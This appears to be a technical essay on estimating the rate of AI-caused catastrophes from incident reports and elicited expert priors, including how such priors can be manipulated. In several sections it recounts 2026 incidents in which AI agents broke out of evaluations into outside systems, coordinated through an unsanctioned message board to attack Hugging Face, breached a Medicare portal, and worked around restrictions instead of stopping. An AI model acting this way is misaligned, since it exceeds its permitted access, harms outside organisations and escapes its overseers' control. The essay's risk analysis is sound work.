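Suppose that a regulator learns of each event with probability q, independently of the others. If events occur at rate λ, reports arrive at rate qλ, and the probability of no reports in exposure T is e^(−λqT). A complete record of exposure qT would have given the same probability. With a gamma(a, b) prior and k reports, the posterior is therefore

gamma(a + k, b + qT)

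As an invented example, take a panel that estimates how often AI agents will cause a catastrophe as large as the one in California's second trigger. The unit is the agent-hour, one agent working for one hour. The panel's prior is gamma(0.2, 20 billion agent-hours), with a mean of one catastrophe per 100 billion agent-hours. Agents then run for another 20 billion hours. The posterior means are:

| Chance that an event leads to a report | After no reports | After one report |
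|---|---|---|
| q = 1.0 | One per 200 billion agent-hours | One per 33 billion |
| q = 0.2 | One per 120 billion | One per 20 billion |
| Unknown, with even odds on 1.0 and 0.2 | One per 148 billion | One per 28 billion |

If every incident is reported, 20 billion hours without a report halve the mean. If the probability of reporting, q, is 0.2, those hours count as four billion, and the mean falls by a sixth.

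A catastrophe could go unreported if investigators misidentify its cause. Fifty deaths would make the news, but investigators might blame human criminals for a billion-dollar theft that an AI agent carried out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody notices the event, a 70% chance that they then trace it to an AI model, a 60% chance that the developer decides it meets the definition, and a 60% chance that the report arrives before the analyst's cut-off date. The probability of a timely report, q, is then about 0.2. Tracing can be slow even when the victim is alert. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED.

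### Silence as evidence of poor reporting

The analyst rarely knows q, and the reports themselves carry some information about it. Under the panel's prior, the probability of no reports is

(b / (b + qT))^a

which is 0.87 if q is 1.0 and 0.96 if q is 0.2. Silence is slightly more likely when reporting is poor. An analyst who began with even odds would now give poor reporting a probability of 53%, and the mean rate in the table's last row reflects that. A single report would have the opposite effect and lower the probability of poor reporting to 27%.

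The shift from 50% to 53% is small because the panel thought a catastrophe unlikely to begin with. An absence of reports is much stronger evidence of poor reporting when the events are common. If experts are confident that lesser incidents are common enough to produce five on average over the period, the chance of no reports is 0.7% with complete reporting and 37% with q at 0.2. Seeing no reports would then move the probability of poor reporting from 50% to 98%. California's record for July 2026 is roughly such a case. Several breakouts occurred and the law did not require a report of any of them, so q was close to zero for that kind of event. When q is zero, the exposure adds no information and the prior does not change.

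Reports alone can only determine qλ, the share of failures reported times the failure rate. If reports double, failures might have doubled, or the share reported might have, so the analyst needs separate evidence on q. Experts can give a distribution for q, but a second list of incidents is better if one exists. Suppose developers report 12 incidents, victims and outside investigators find 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The developers reported 6 of the outsiders' 10, so q is about 0.6 and the true total is about 12/0.6, or 20. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous incidents probably end up on both, which makes the estimate of q too high. Outsiders can't match the lists from anonymised totals, though the state offices could do it privately.

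### Reports that arrive late

The people affected by some of the incidents disclosed in 2026 did not learn of them for months. *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October.

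Legal deadlines limit only part of such a delay, because they don't cover the months before anyone notices the incident. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has determined, or has reason to believe, that one occurred.

Late reports matter more when use is growing fast. If every report takes three months to arrive and use is steady, the record at year-end covers the first nine months, or 75% of the year's use. If use doubles every quarter, the four quarters have 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of use, and the record covers 7 of the 15 units, or 47%. An analyst who ignored the delay would treat the last and busiest quarter as free of incidents before any report from it could have arrived.

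### Choosing the unit of exposure

The examples so far assume that somebody has counted agent-hours. Developers could count them from their own logs, but an outsider is more likely to know the number of models on the market or the number of users. The choice of measure affects the forecast because these quantities grow at different speeds. The next table uses invented figures for two years without a catastrophe. It divides half a failure by the exposure over those years, which is the Jeffreys estimate, and multiplies the resulting rate by the exposure expected next year.

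| Unit | Past two years | Next year | Expected catastrophes next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Model-years | 22 | 15 | 0.34 |
| User-years | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 |
| Agent-hours | 11 billion | 50 billion | 2.3 |

These figures are far too high to take literally, because the default prior contains no knowledge of AI. The ninefold spread between them comes entirely from the choice of unit. Counting calendar years assumes that the danger stays the same however much people use AI, while counting agent-hours assumes that it grows in proportion to use.

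The right unit of exposure depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If a malicious user causes it, the number of users matters most. If an agent causes it through a rare mistake, agent-hours are a better unit. If the cause is a flaw in one model, a million copies of that model are closer to one trial than to a million, so the number of different models may be the better measure. A panel could elicit a separate rate for each route, in its own unit, and add up the resulting forecasts.

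Internal use complicates all four units. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so counting customers or released models would have missed the exposure that led to the intrusion. SB 53's incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved, and large developers must regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. But the law does not require them to report the number of hours of internal use.

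Rates per hour can also look deceptively small. Murray and colleagues convert the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 aircraft-years. A million AI agents running around the clock would accumulate a billion hours in six weeks. At the panel's prior mean of one catastrophe per 100 billion agent-hours, they would cause one about every 11 years. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The risk from these agents would be almost 9,000 times that threshold.

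### From precursors to catastrophes

As the catastrophe has not happened, most of the available evidence will concern precursors, such as an agent that breaks into an outside organisation's computers. The experts estimate the probability that a precursor of this kind escalates into a catastrophe, and the analyst multiplies it by the observed rate:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × P(catastrophe | precursor)

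Murray and colleagues, whose risk models have a similar structure, list incident reports among the evidence that could inform these models, but note that there is little data on harm AI has caused.

Suppose regulators learn of 20 precursors in 20 billion agent-hours and reporting is complete, so the observed rate is one per billion agent-hours. The experts' median for the escalation probability is one in 1,000, with 5th and 95th percentiles of one in 10,000 and one in 100. If the distribution is lognormal, its mean is about one in 375, so the mean catastrophe rate is about one per 375 billion agent-hours.

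Nearly all the uncertainty in that result comes from the escalation probability. Twenty events fix the precursor rate fairly well, with a 90% range of about 0.7 to 1.4 per billion agent-hours. The 95th percentile of the escalation probability is 100 times its 5th, and the same ratio for the product of the rate and the probability is 106. Four times as much data at the same precursor rate would reduce the product's ratio only to 101. With the incident reports, experts no longer have to judge the frequency of catastrophe directly, but they still have to judge the probability of escalation, which may be easier.

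The incident record only slowly improves the estimate of how often precursors escalate to catastrophe. If one precursor in 100 did, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 20 precursors. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence would take about 300 precursors without a catastrophe.

The calculation also covers only catastrophes that start with a computer break-in. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen without breaking into any computers. The panel's direct prior had a mean of one catastrophe per 100 billion agent-hours from all causes. If break-ins caused one per 375 billion, other routes would account for almost three-quarters of the risk, and the experts can say whether that share seems right to them.

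Incomplete reporting now pushes the estimate up. If q is 0.2, the 20 reported precursors imply about 100 real ones, and the catastrophe rate becomes one per 75 billion agent-hours. This is higher than the panel's prior for all causes together, so one of the estimates has to change. The escalation probability is a likely source of the conflict, because an expert who judged it with famous incidents in mind has probably given a figure that is too high for minor, unreported ones. The elicitor should therefore specify whether the question covers every precursor or only reported ones.

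### Which of the 2026 cases count

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to *Fortune* in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic's report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. The Governor of California's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An analyst could count anywhere from a handful to several dozen incidents in these disclosures.

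How much these reports change an expert's prior depends largely on what the expert counts as a precursor. Most would probably count the Medicare breach, since it involved access to a system that held sensitive data. The false police tip is harder to classify. One expert might count it because a model acted on the real world when nobody had intended it to, while another might see a nuisance with no plausible path to mass harm. Anthropic found that in most of its cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some experts will find this the most worrying detail in the report, and others will see it as ordinary persistence at a task.

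Either a broad or a narrow definition of an incident can work if the experts use it throughout. A broad definition might give 40 incidents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of escalating to catastrophe, while a narrow one might give four, each with a one in 1,000 chance. Both imply 0.004 expected catastrophes over the period. Multiplying the broad count by the narrow probability gives 0.04, which is ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make when one person collects the incidents and another questions the experts.

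Whether to treat incidents as independent is just as contentious. The evaluator METR found in its August inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If the 20 precursors in the earlier example included this one, counting each agent separately would raise the total to 719 and multiply the estimated catastrophe rate by about 36. But the agents were in the same evaluation and coordinated with one another, so it makes more sense to count one event. The number of agents can still matter, because an expert may think an attack by 700 agents is more likely to escalate than an attack by one.

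OpenAI's 19 cases may overlap in a similar way if several came from the same model, test or weakness. If they had only six separate causes, the analyst would have six independent events, so the estimated rate would fall by about two-thirds and the ratio between its 95th and 5th percentiles would rise from about two to almost four. The cases might also be concentrated in May and June because investigators searched those months most thoroughly, rather than because agents misbehaved more then.

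Experts could agree on the count and still disagree about escalation. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, whereas Mission Local described an effort to steal the answers. An expert who thinks the behaviour was a peculiar response to being graded will expect less of it in ordinary use, and will give a much lower probability than one who thinks the agents would break into other systems whenever that helped them finish a task. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, which is evidence that defences can work, but it is one case, and the next target may be less alert. If the panel had read about these cases when it gave its prior, adding them to the formula would count them twice.

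All these calculations assume a rate that still applies to the systems now in use, which is doubtful here. After its October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should make some of the incidents it described much harder to repeat, but newer models may be better at breaking out. One crude remedy is to give old evidence less weight, for example by counting each old incident and agent-hour as half. The 20 precursors in 20 billion hours then become 10 in 10 billion. The estimated rate stays the same, but the ratio between its 95th and 5th percentiles grows from about two to almost three, which is still small compared with the hundredfold range for the escalation probability.

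## How an elicited prior can be manipulated and how to detect it

The people who know a technology best often have a stake in the estimate of its failure rate. A developer may need a low figure to get a licence, and a campaigner may want a high one to get a law passed. Either can influence the prior at almost every step, from choosing the panel to counting incidents years later, often without lying.

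### Motives

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call a bias motivational when the desirability of an event, outcome or choice influences someone's judgement of it. The bias can be deliberate, as when someone gives a low cost estimate to win a contract, or unnoticed, as in wishful thinking. It can also make estimates too high, because some risk assessors deliberately choose a cautious figure at each step. Multiplying four figures that are each three times too high gives a result 81 times too high.

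Experts usually accept a correction when they have broken a rule of probability, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider every motivational bias hard to correct. They found only anecdotal evidence for the bias that matters most here, in which an expert's preference for a particular decision influences the estimate.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports better evidence, from an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If AI experts' estimates had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a shift of that size would make the two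 sides' estimates differ by a factor of seven. Nobody has run the experiment on AI experts, so this is only an indication of scale.

Studies of real cases also find that experts tend to favour the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies cannot explain why. Lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them, or the job may change the experts' views. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how experts could come to feel part of a team and unconsciously give more attention to evidence that suits it. The organiser of a panel has to guard against both biased selection and this later shift in experts' views.

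### Choosing the panel, the wording and the dossier

In Lohn's example, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. If a panel of ten has four concerned experts, replacing two sceptics with two more concerned experts raises the average from 10% to 15%, but it raises the median from 0.1% to 25%. The median protects well against a single extreme estimate but very poorly against an organiser who picks the panel to get a particular result.

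A lopsided panel is easiest to spot if the organisers publish the names of everyone they considered, who they invited and who refused. They can also deliberately recruit people who disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the organisers brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views on the danger. This makes the balance between the camps visible, although someone still has to choose that balance.

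Conflicts of interest are especially hard to avoid in AI. Xing and Morrow advise against eliciting judgements from a licensee's employees, or from people who receive substantive support from one, unless their knowledge is unique. The few companies that train the most capable AI models hold most of the unpublished test results and incident logs. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of the people who have seen this evidence, but nearly all of them could qualify for the exception if "unique" were read generously. Outsiders may have conflicts too. Some depend on a developer for access or hope to work for one, and others work for charities whose donors are worried about AI.

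Drawing experts from a small number of employers also yields fewer independent opinions, because colleagues see the same internal evidence and hear the same arguments. If the errors of ten experts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent experts.

The NRC's division of roles offers a partial solution. Its "resource experts" present data and answer questions but, unlike its "proponent experts", give no estimates. Developers' staff could serve as resource experts, as long as the panel can demand results the staff did not choose to present.

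The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than the choice of panel members. Readers discussing *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey of the public in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. The two versions may also have given different example probabilities, so the format might not explain the whole drop. Specialists are probably less suggestible, but an organiser should still test several wordings on people outside the panel and publish the results.

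The dossier can have a similar effect if it opens with the number one side prefers. The sign is that the experts' medians cluster around that number and their reasons don't explain it. Xing and Morrow recommend handing out the data only after the experts have had some training on biases. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest giving different experts different starting points. An organiser could do this by opening the dossier with a high published estimate for half the panel and a low one for the other half. The gap between the two halves' answers would show how strongly the opening figure had influenced them.

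### Gaming the seed questions

An expert can try to gain weight under Cooke's model by giving extremely wide ranges. With ten seed questions, all the true answers then fall inside the ranges. If five of them lie above the expert's medians, the statistical accuracy score is a respectable 0.55.

The information score offsets most of this gain. Suppose this expert, the hedger, gives the lowest and highest values on the panel for every question and puts the median halfway between them. The hedger's information score is then only 0.018 on a uniform background. The table compares the hedger with two honest but overconfident experts, whose ranges are a tenth as wide, and with a second hedger, who uses a trick explained below.

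| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Accuracy | Information | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Honest, misses four of ten | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Honest, misses six of ten | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.9 | 0.0035 |
| Hedger with false medians | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

The hedger gets about a nineteenth of the weight of the expert who misses four answers, but almost three times the weight of the expert who misses six. With a 5% cut-off, the expert who misses six gets no weight. If every other member fails the cut-off, the hedger gets all the weight. If four colleagues each had a 73% chance of failing (the rate in the older Delft studies) and failed independently, all four would fail 28% of the time.

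The hedger with false medians does much better. For five questions this expert puts the median just above the bottom of the range, 1% of the way across, and for the other five just below the top. As long as the true answers lie between those points, five fall above the medians and five below, even if the expert knows nothing about them. This puts half of the expert's stated probability in a narrow interval where the expert does not think the answer is, but the information score rises with any concentration of probability, whether or not the expert believes it. The hedger's weight is four times that of the honest expert who misses four answers.

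This trick is easy to spot because half the medians sit near the bottom of very wide ranges and half near the top. A facilitator can also ask whether the expert would rather bet on the truth lying above or below the median. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend such hypothetical bets against motivational bias in general. They report that most experts prefer one side and can then easily be persuaded to move the median.

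A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. Hanea and Nane describe Cooke's weights as "asymptotically strictly proper" when the cut-off is above zero, meaning this holds in the limit of a very large number of seeds. Ten seeds are far too few, since a hedger whose ranges never miss would need 38, with the answers split evenly around the medians, to fall below the 5% cut-off. Even with more seeds, some false answers would go undetected, because the accuracy score depends only on totals across all the questions. An expert who used false medians and deliberately missed one answer in 20 on each side would have perfect totals with any number of seeds.

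The organiser can manipulate the seeds too, by choosing subjects that suit one side or, less obviously, by dropping seeds as "ambiguous" after seeing the answers. If the organiser removes one high miss and one low miss from the record of the expert who missed four answers, that expert's accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.69. To limit biased selection, two outside experts with opposing views could each nominate candidate seeds, with the final set drawn at random from the combined list. The organiser should publish every candidate, and delete a seed after the answers come in only if the scores are reported both with and without it.

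### Shading the target

An expert who answers every seed question sincerely can still misstate their view on the target question, because the model scores only the seeds. In the earlier example of a failure rate with no record, expert B had 41% of the weight and gave a 50% chance that the rate was above one in 10,000 a year. If B said 5% instead, the pooled probability would fall from 24% to 5%, and under global weights B's weight would stay the same. If the target were next year's pump failures, B's misstatement would show up in the count within a year. For a catastrophe expected once in 10,000 or a million years, B will probably retire before any evidence arrives.

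Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, note that well-designed payments based on the outcome can make honesty an expert's best policy when the event will be observed, but not when it lies far in the future or would be a disaster. They also cite a general result that, if experts' preferences can take any form, the only pooling rule nobody can manipulate is one that lets a single expert decide.

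The analyst therefore has to look for inconsistencies. An expert might give a range of four orders of magnitude for the rarest fault in the seed questions but only one order of magnitude for the catastrophe, which is rarer still. Another might estimate the catastrophe's rate at one in a million but, when asked separately about the initiating event and the failure of each safeguard, give probabilities that multiply to one in 10,000. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend splitting questions up this way because it is harder to be wishful about every part. A determined expert can make the parts agree with the desired answer, but then has to defend each one to colleagues who may know that part better.

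### Moving the pool with one answer

Suppose five experts all believe that a technology fails catastrophically once in 100,000 years, and each gives an exponential distribution with that mean. One of them decides to misreport:

| Rate the fifth expert reports | Mean of the linear pool | Geometric mean of the five rates | Mean of the logarithmic pool | Mean of the median pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
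| 10⁻⁵ (honest) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ |

Someone who knows the pooling rule in advance can tell which way to exaggerate. Overstating the risk can multiply the linear pool's mean by 200, and understating it can divide the logarithmic pool's mean by two million. Each pool barely moves in the other direction.

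The median pool in the last column is one of Laraki and Varloot's proposals. For each possible failure rate, it takes the median of the experts' probabilities that the true rate is that low or lower. It meets a condition that Laraki and Varloot call level-strategyproofness. Suppose the legal limit is one failure in 1,000 years, and an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the true rate is higher. Under any rule that meets this condition, the expert cannot bring the pooled probability closer to 30% by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly.

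However, a median pool may discard most of the panel's answers. If three experts give exponential distributions with means of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, it returns the middle one. An expert who has noticed a danger that the others missed would have no effect. Laraki and Varloot's other rule, the proportional cumulative, builds the prior from the lowest third of the lowest expert's distribution, the middle third of the middle expert's and the highest third of the highest expert's. For these three experts, its mean is 7.0 × 10⁻³, about twice that of the linear pool. So although the rule protects the probability of crossing a limit from manipulation, one high answer can still greatly raise the mean.

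Under both rules, experts who want the pool to match their own beliefs gain nothing by exaggerating. But a consultant who wants the licence granted whatever the risk will still report a tiny rate, and a median can only limit that report's influence to one vote.

### A prior that no report can change

Two priors with the same mean can respond to new evidence in completely different ways, which gives an interested party a less conspicuous way to cheat. The invented AI panel's prior was gamma(0.2, 20 billion agent-hours), with a mean of one catastrophe per 100 billion agent-hours. The table compares it with two others that have the same mean, after another 20 billion agent-hours with complete reporting:

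| Prior | Mean after no catastrophe | Mean after three catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| gamma(0.2, 20 billion) | One per 200 billion | One per 12.5 billion |
| gamma(200, 20 trillion) | One per 100.1 billion | One per 98.6 billion |
| gamma(0.002, 0.2 billion) | One per 10.1 trillion | One per 6.7 billion |

With the second prior, three catastrophes raise the estimate by just over 1%, and it would take about 200 to double it. A developer who expects trouble would like this prior because later reports would barely change the estimate. One who expects a quiet year would prefer the third, which makes the technology look a hundred times safer after the same clean record. All three priors have the same mean, so anyone who reads only the mean will miss these differences.

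An analyst can detect both priors from their percentiles. The second prior's 95th percentile is only 26% above its 5th, a precision that nobody could have about an event that has never happened. The third has a median of practically zero. The second also has the weight of 20 trillion agent-hours of experience, which the analyst can compare with the hours that agents have actually run. The best defence is to publish two numbers beside every prior: how much failure-free operation would halve the mean, and how many failures in the next year would double it. The check for conflict between prior and data is a useful second defence. Under the second prior, the probability of three or more catastrophes in 20 billion hours is only about 0.1%, so that outcome would trigger a review of the prior if the threshold had been set at 1% beforehand.

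### After the panel has finished

Once the prior is fixed, the easiest thing to manipulate is the count of events. Under the panel's original prior, one catastrophe in 20 billion agent-hours gives a posterior mean rate of one per 33 billion agent-hours, while none gives one per 200 billion. Bringing the higher estimate down to the lower one honestly would take another 200 billion agent-hours without a catastrophe. Reclassifying the event as a cyberattack by human criminals would have the same effect without any further operation.

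Signs of this include a cluster of incidents just below the reporting threshold, and outside investigators repeatedly finding events missing from the developer's list. People who don't know how a decision would affect the estimate should classify the incidents, using logs that the developer cannot edit. When a case is really disputed, as the 1991 reactor leak was, the analyst can publish an estimate for each classification.

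Eliciting again only after bad news is harder to criticise, because a catastrophe is often a good reason for a new panel. Suppose there are three periods of 20 billion agent-hours each, with a single catastrophe in the second. Ordinary updating gives a final mean of one catastrophe per 67 billion agent-hours. If a new panel meets after the catastrophe, accepts that engineers have fixed the fault and returns to the original prior, the clean third period brings the mean to one per 200 billion. This practice biases the estimated rate downward, because clean periods lower it and a catastrophe only resets it to the original prior. A new panel can also set the rate too high. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list the tendency to overstate the probability of events that come easily to mind, which may affect a panel that meets in the week after a disaster. Regulators can avoid both problems by fixing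 the dates of new elicitations in advance, adding triggers for surprisingly good records as well as bad ones, and publishing the ordinary update beside each new prior.

An analyst can also choose the most convenient pooling rule after seeing the answers. Simulated panels add many more choices. Lorenz and Fritz list as an advantage that an analyst can cheaply repeat an elicitation with different evidence, wording, personas or language models. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, which makes it hard to keep repeating one until it gives the desired result. A sponsor with a simulated panel could run 20 versions in a day and publish one. If the versions' estimates vary with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the lowest of 20 will typically be about a ninth of the median. Lorenz and Fritz had a good reason to reword their ransomware question,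 and they reported the change, but a sponsor could keep claiming that the question was ambiguous and rewording it until the estimate was the one they wanted.

Their method also records every prompt, reason and revision, so an outsider can repeat the published run and vary it. The record does not show unpublished runs. A regulator could require the sponsor to register the models, prompts and number of runs beforehand, or run the panel itself.

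### How well the safeguards work

Disclosing interests is easy and necessary, but it is weak protection against manipulation. Xing and Morrow want each expert to disclose potential conflicts publicly. They also repeat older NRC advice to get a written statement that covers close working relationships and views that no evidence could change. Readers then know who might be biased but not by how much, and the experts may not know either. Laraki and Varloot note that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees' recommendations 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies. A declared conflict can still influence a decision if the expert keeps a vote.

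Sealed predictive seeds are stronger because the organiser cannot pick them knowing that a favoured expert got them right. The experts' answers should also be sealed so that nobody can revise them as the results come in. In an AI elicitation, if a seed question is about how many incidents a developer will report next quarter, that developer's employees may still be able to influence the answer, so they should not be scored on it.

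Fixing the rules in a written plan beforehand prevents most of the manipulation an analyst could attempt after seeing the answers. The plan should specify the pooling rule, the background scale, the cut-off, the shape of the curve, the cut-off date for evidence and the conditions for excluding an expert. It cannot foresee every problem. In one NRC project on human error, an expert kept answering a different question from the one on the form despite repeated explanations, and the lead integrator left out that expert's judgement. This was sensible, but an analyst could use the same power to remove an expert whose answers were inconvenient. The plan can therefore require the analyst to publish the result with and without each departure from it.

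Peer review is the natural check on these departures, and the NRC wants reviewers to follow the work from the start. Xing and Morrow admit that frequent contact with a project can make reviewers less objective. They also tell reviewers to judge the reasons for any weights but not the details of the weighting, which would leave some of the tricks described above outside their review. For a contested technology, the sponsor should not be the only one choosing the reviewers, and at least one reviewer should recalculate the scores and the pooled result from the raw answers.

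Outsiders can do that recalculation only if the organisers publish the individual answers. Xing and Morrow expect experts to be willing to be identified publicly with their judgements. In AI this could backfire, because an employee who gives a high figure under their own name may be penalised at work, and one who expects to be named may lower their figure to avoid this. The organisers could instead publish each answer with a letter in place of the name and the type of employer beside it, and give the key only to the reviewers. If the panel is so small that the type of employer may identify someone, the reviewers can do the analysis by employer type privately.

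Anyone who has the individual answers can leave out one expert at a time and recalculate the prior. In the table of five experts, removing the one who reported 10⁻² cuts the linear pool's mean by a factor of 200. This shows whose reasons the analyst needs to read most carefully.

The check should include experts who received no weight. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which removing one such expert lowered the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3, because every expert's answers help set the intrinsic range. An expert with zero weight could therefore still raise the estimate of a catastrophic failure rate by giving an extreme upper limit.

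de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke’s Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis, removed experts and seeds in this way from 49 studies and found that pools from larger panels were more stable. Item-weighted pools and optimised global-weighted pools were more robust than the others. This may be partly because optimisation often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, so that removing most of the others changes little. The thesis measured how steady the pool's scores were, and a pool can have steady scores on the seeds while one expert controls its answer to the target.

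Leaving out one expert also doesn't detect a bias that the expert shares with colleagues. If four of ten panellists work for the same developer and lean the same way, removing any one of them barely changes the prior. The analyst should also leave out each employer's staff as a group, then everyone who depends on the industry, then everyone whose work depends on concern about AI risk. If leaving out one of these groups changes the prior by a factor of ten, the analyst should show the regulator both figures.
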